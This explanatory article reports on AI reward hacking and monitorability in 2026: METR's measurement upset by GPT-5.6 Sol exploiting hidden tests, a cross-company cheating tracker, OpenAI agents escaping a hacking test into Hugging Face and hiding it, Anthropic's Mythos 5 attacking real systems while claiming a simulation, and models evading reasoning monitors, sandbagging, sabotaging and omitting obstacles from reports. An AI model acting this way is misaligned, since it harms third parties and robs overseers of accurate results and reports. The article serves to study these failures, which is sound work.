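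### Cheating that upset a measurement

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

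METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did both. On one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. The result then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

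| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so whether the model's horizon is shorter or longer than 12 hours depends only on how cheating is scored.

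Dropping the attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The usual rule may understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without one, but it is the right rule for someone who needs the work done.

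METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Rates of cheating across companies

METR's result concerns one model. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker that runs many companies' models through the same tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

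| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst. Gray Swan's announcement names five models as having the lowest rates, from 0.7% to 9.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra isn't among them. The 0.7% figure conflicts with press reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, so the announcement and the press reports may rely on different versions of the results.

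Small differences in this table mean little because there are only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. A score of 62.8%, however, requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

These companies presumably all use checked rewards in some form. If so, the differences between their models suggest that such training doesn't by itself determine how often a model cheats, and that much depends on how carefully the developer checks its environments and what else it trains for. The comparison is rough, though, because Flash is Google's lighter line of models and the others include flagships.

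How often models cheat also depends on the shortcuts available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 somewhat older models on tasks where they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby metadata or tamper with the function that graded them. The highest rate was only 13.9%, for a model in DeepSeek's R1 line, and the lowest was 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when an easier path is blocked. If so, a benchmark of tasks that models can solve would understate how severely they cheat on tasks they can't.

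Gray Swan funds its own public tests and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private work for AI laboratories, and OpenAI used it to test GPT-6 Astra's resistance to malicious instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the company had given GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model a hacking challenge during pre-release testing, and the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that they also tried to hide what they had done.

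According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the agents broke out to look for answers to the test, which would make the attack a case of reward hacking.

Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic had trained in environments that rewarded cheating, also attacked other systems to get an answer key, though in simulated exercises. The experiment makes a link to training plausible, because it shows that rewarding cheating can help lead a model to break out of a test for a better score. But it can't show that this happened at OpenAI without evidence of at least how often OpenAI's training environments had rewarded cheating. The task also matters, because the agents were already trying to hack something, and a model told to break into a system may need little extra encouragement to break into the wrong one.

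OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to escape so it can find weaknesses, and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

### Stated reasons that did not guide the action

Anthropic had four incidents of its own and has published much more about the reasoning behind them. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because the partner's environments were misconfigured. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

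The most serious one involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and used credentials leaked by a computer that installed it. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that judgement, after two kinds of experiment:

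- The researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

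The stated belief in a simulation therefore seems to have been a rationalisation, because if it had been driving the attack, weakening it should have weakened the attack. Studies of small models had already found reasoning traces that didn't affect the answer, but here the trace also misled a safeguard. When Anthropic ran a new monitor that reads reasoning traces on the transcript, it accepted the argument that nothing was real and raised no alarm. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

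The evidence on training is mixed. Anthropic found this kind of biased reasoning in transcripts from its reinforcement learning runs, but it didn't become more common as the runs went on, which counts against the idea that the rewards directly taught it. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. This evidence concerns biased reasoning, but Anthropic also identified a second fault, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Rewarding a model only for finishing the task seems more likely to encourage this second fault.

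In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before taking the action, they always wrote that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do to a real target. Most of this evidence is also Anthropic's assessment of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

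### How readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is

Catching such behaviour depends partly on what OpenAI calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I'll cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it.

For a while, the evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which researchers told models to alter their reasoning traces, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. One model told to avoid "XOR" used it, noted the slip in its trace, and then used it four more times. A model that can't alter its trace on request presumably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. In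 open models, RLVR reduced control over traces by more than a factor of ten.

By September the picture had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's figures for how often three successive models altered their traces as told, on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Altered its trace as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
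| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, as can training on text that other models wrote. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture let a model solve more problems without writing a trace. The paper describes the measures of both abilities as imperfect, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

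The March study found that RLVR reduces control, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The two studies may have used different rewards or models of different ability. Either way, several parts of training affect how readable a trace is, and checked rewards can't be the only cause of Astra's score.

A model that can disguise its reasoning does not necessarily do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), most of the worrying results come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade its monitors. Under those instructions, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Financial Express adds that when Astra was merely told that a monitor was reading its reasoning trace, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only commands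 to tools.

OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Bensinger reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. Turpin and colleagues expected this of exploits that take several steps of planning.

OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the system that raised those flags relied on reasoning traces, part of the improvement could be due to traces that reveal less. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the models in simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked a third party's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often noted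 the limits of the task in its trace and then exceeded them, so a reader could have seen the problem in those runs. Stating the limits more explicitly made such attacks much rarer.

### Low cheating rates from models that recognise tests

GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, is harder to assess. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its trace. It did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Such omissions matter to ordinary users, who often have only the report to rely on.

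The 0.8% rate could therefore mean that OpenAI has largely trained the cheating out, or that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI counts how often a model reasons about being graded or monitored, but it can only count reasoning that the model writes down.

In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports crude misconduct would probably notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. By this argument alone, either many faults or few could be cause for concern. METR thinks outsiders can tell improvement from concealment only if they look beyond test results and have deep access to a developer's internal systems. It also credits OpenAI with not penalising models for what they write in their traces,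 since penalties would encourage them to write less.

thezvi is more pessimistic and expects the monitoring of traces to lose most of its value soon, at least where it matters. OpenAI agrees that it needs other methods. One option is to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works.

### Mathematics that a machine can check

Disguised reasoning matters less if people can check the finished work without trusting its author. The post by thezvi mentions, without assessing it, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, produced with Claude's help. It is written in Lean, the language whose checker graded the logic puzzles in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, regardless of how the developer trained the model or whether the reasoning trace showed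 the model's actual reasoning.

As with the puzzles, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author claims. Suppose a paper claims that every solution of some equation stays finite, but the Lean version has a typo in one condition, so no solution satisfies it. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, because any claim about all the members of an empty set is true. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem's statement, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work when the proof is long and the statement is short, but much less when the statement depends on pages of new definitions.

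Readers also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters. If a paper has no formal proof, they have to check the mathematics too.

### Research that is harder to check

To judge how well GPT-6.2 Astra could help to improve AI systems, OpenAI tested it on the parts of experimental research that are easy to score. thezvi lists five of these tests. The model had to find the cause of failed experiments from their code and logs, write a program that performs a calculation faster than a reference version, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained language model on a set task, and build models that make accurate predictions on unseen data. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to reach its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

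Progress on such tests fits Wei's rule about checkable tasks. An agent can check for itself whether its code runs and its experiments finish, and a developer can reward it for both. But no program can determine whether an experiment answers the question that prompted it, or whether the answer is worth having.

People have to judge those things. For example, researchers could give agents the question behind an unpublished paper and ask its authors to assess the results. The authors would be well qualified to spot a weak experiment but might be less receptive to an approach unlike their own. Mixing the agents' papers with other people's papers on the same question, and hiding who wrote which, would reduce that bias.

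In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model doing research could alter results or mislead researchers about its experiments. Such work might look ordinary and get past both automated checks and human reviewers.
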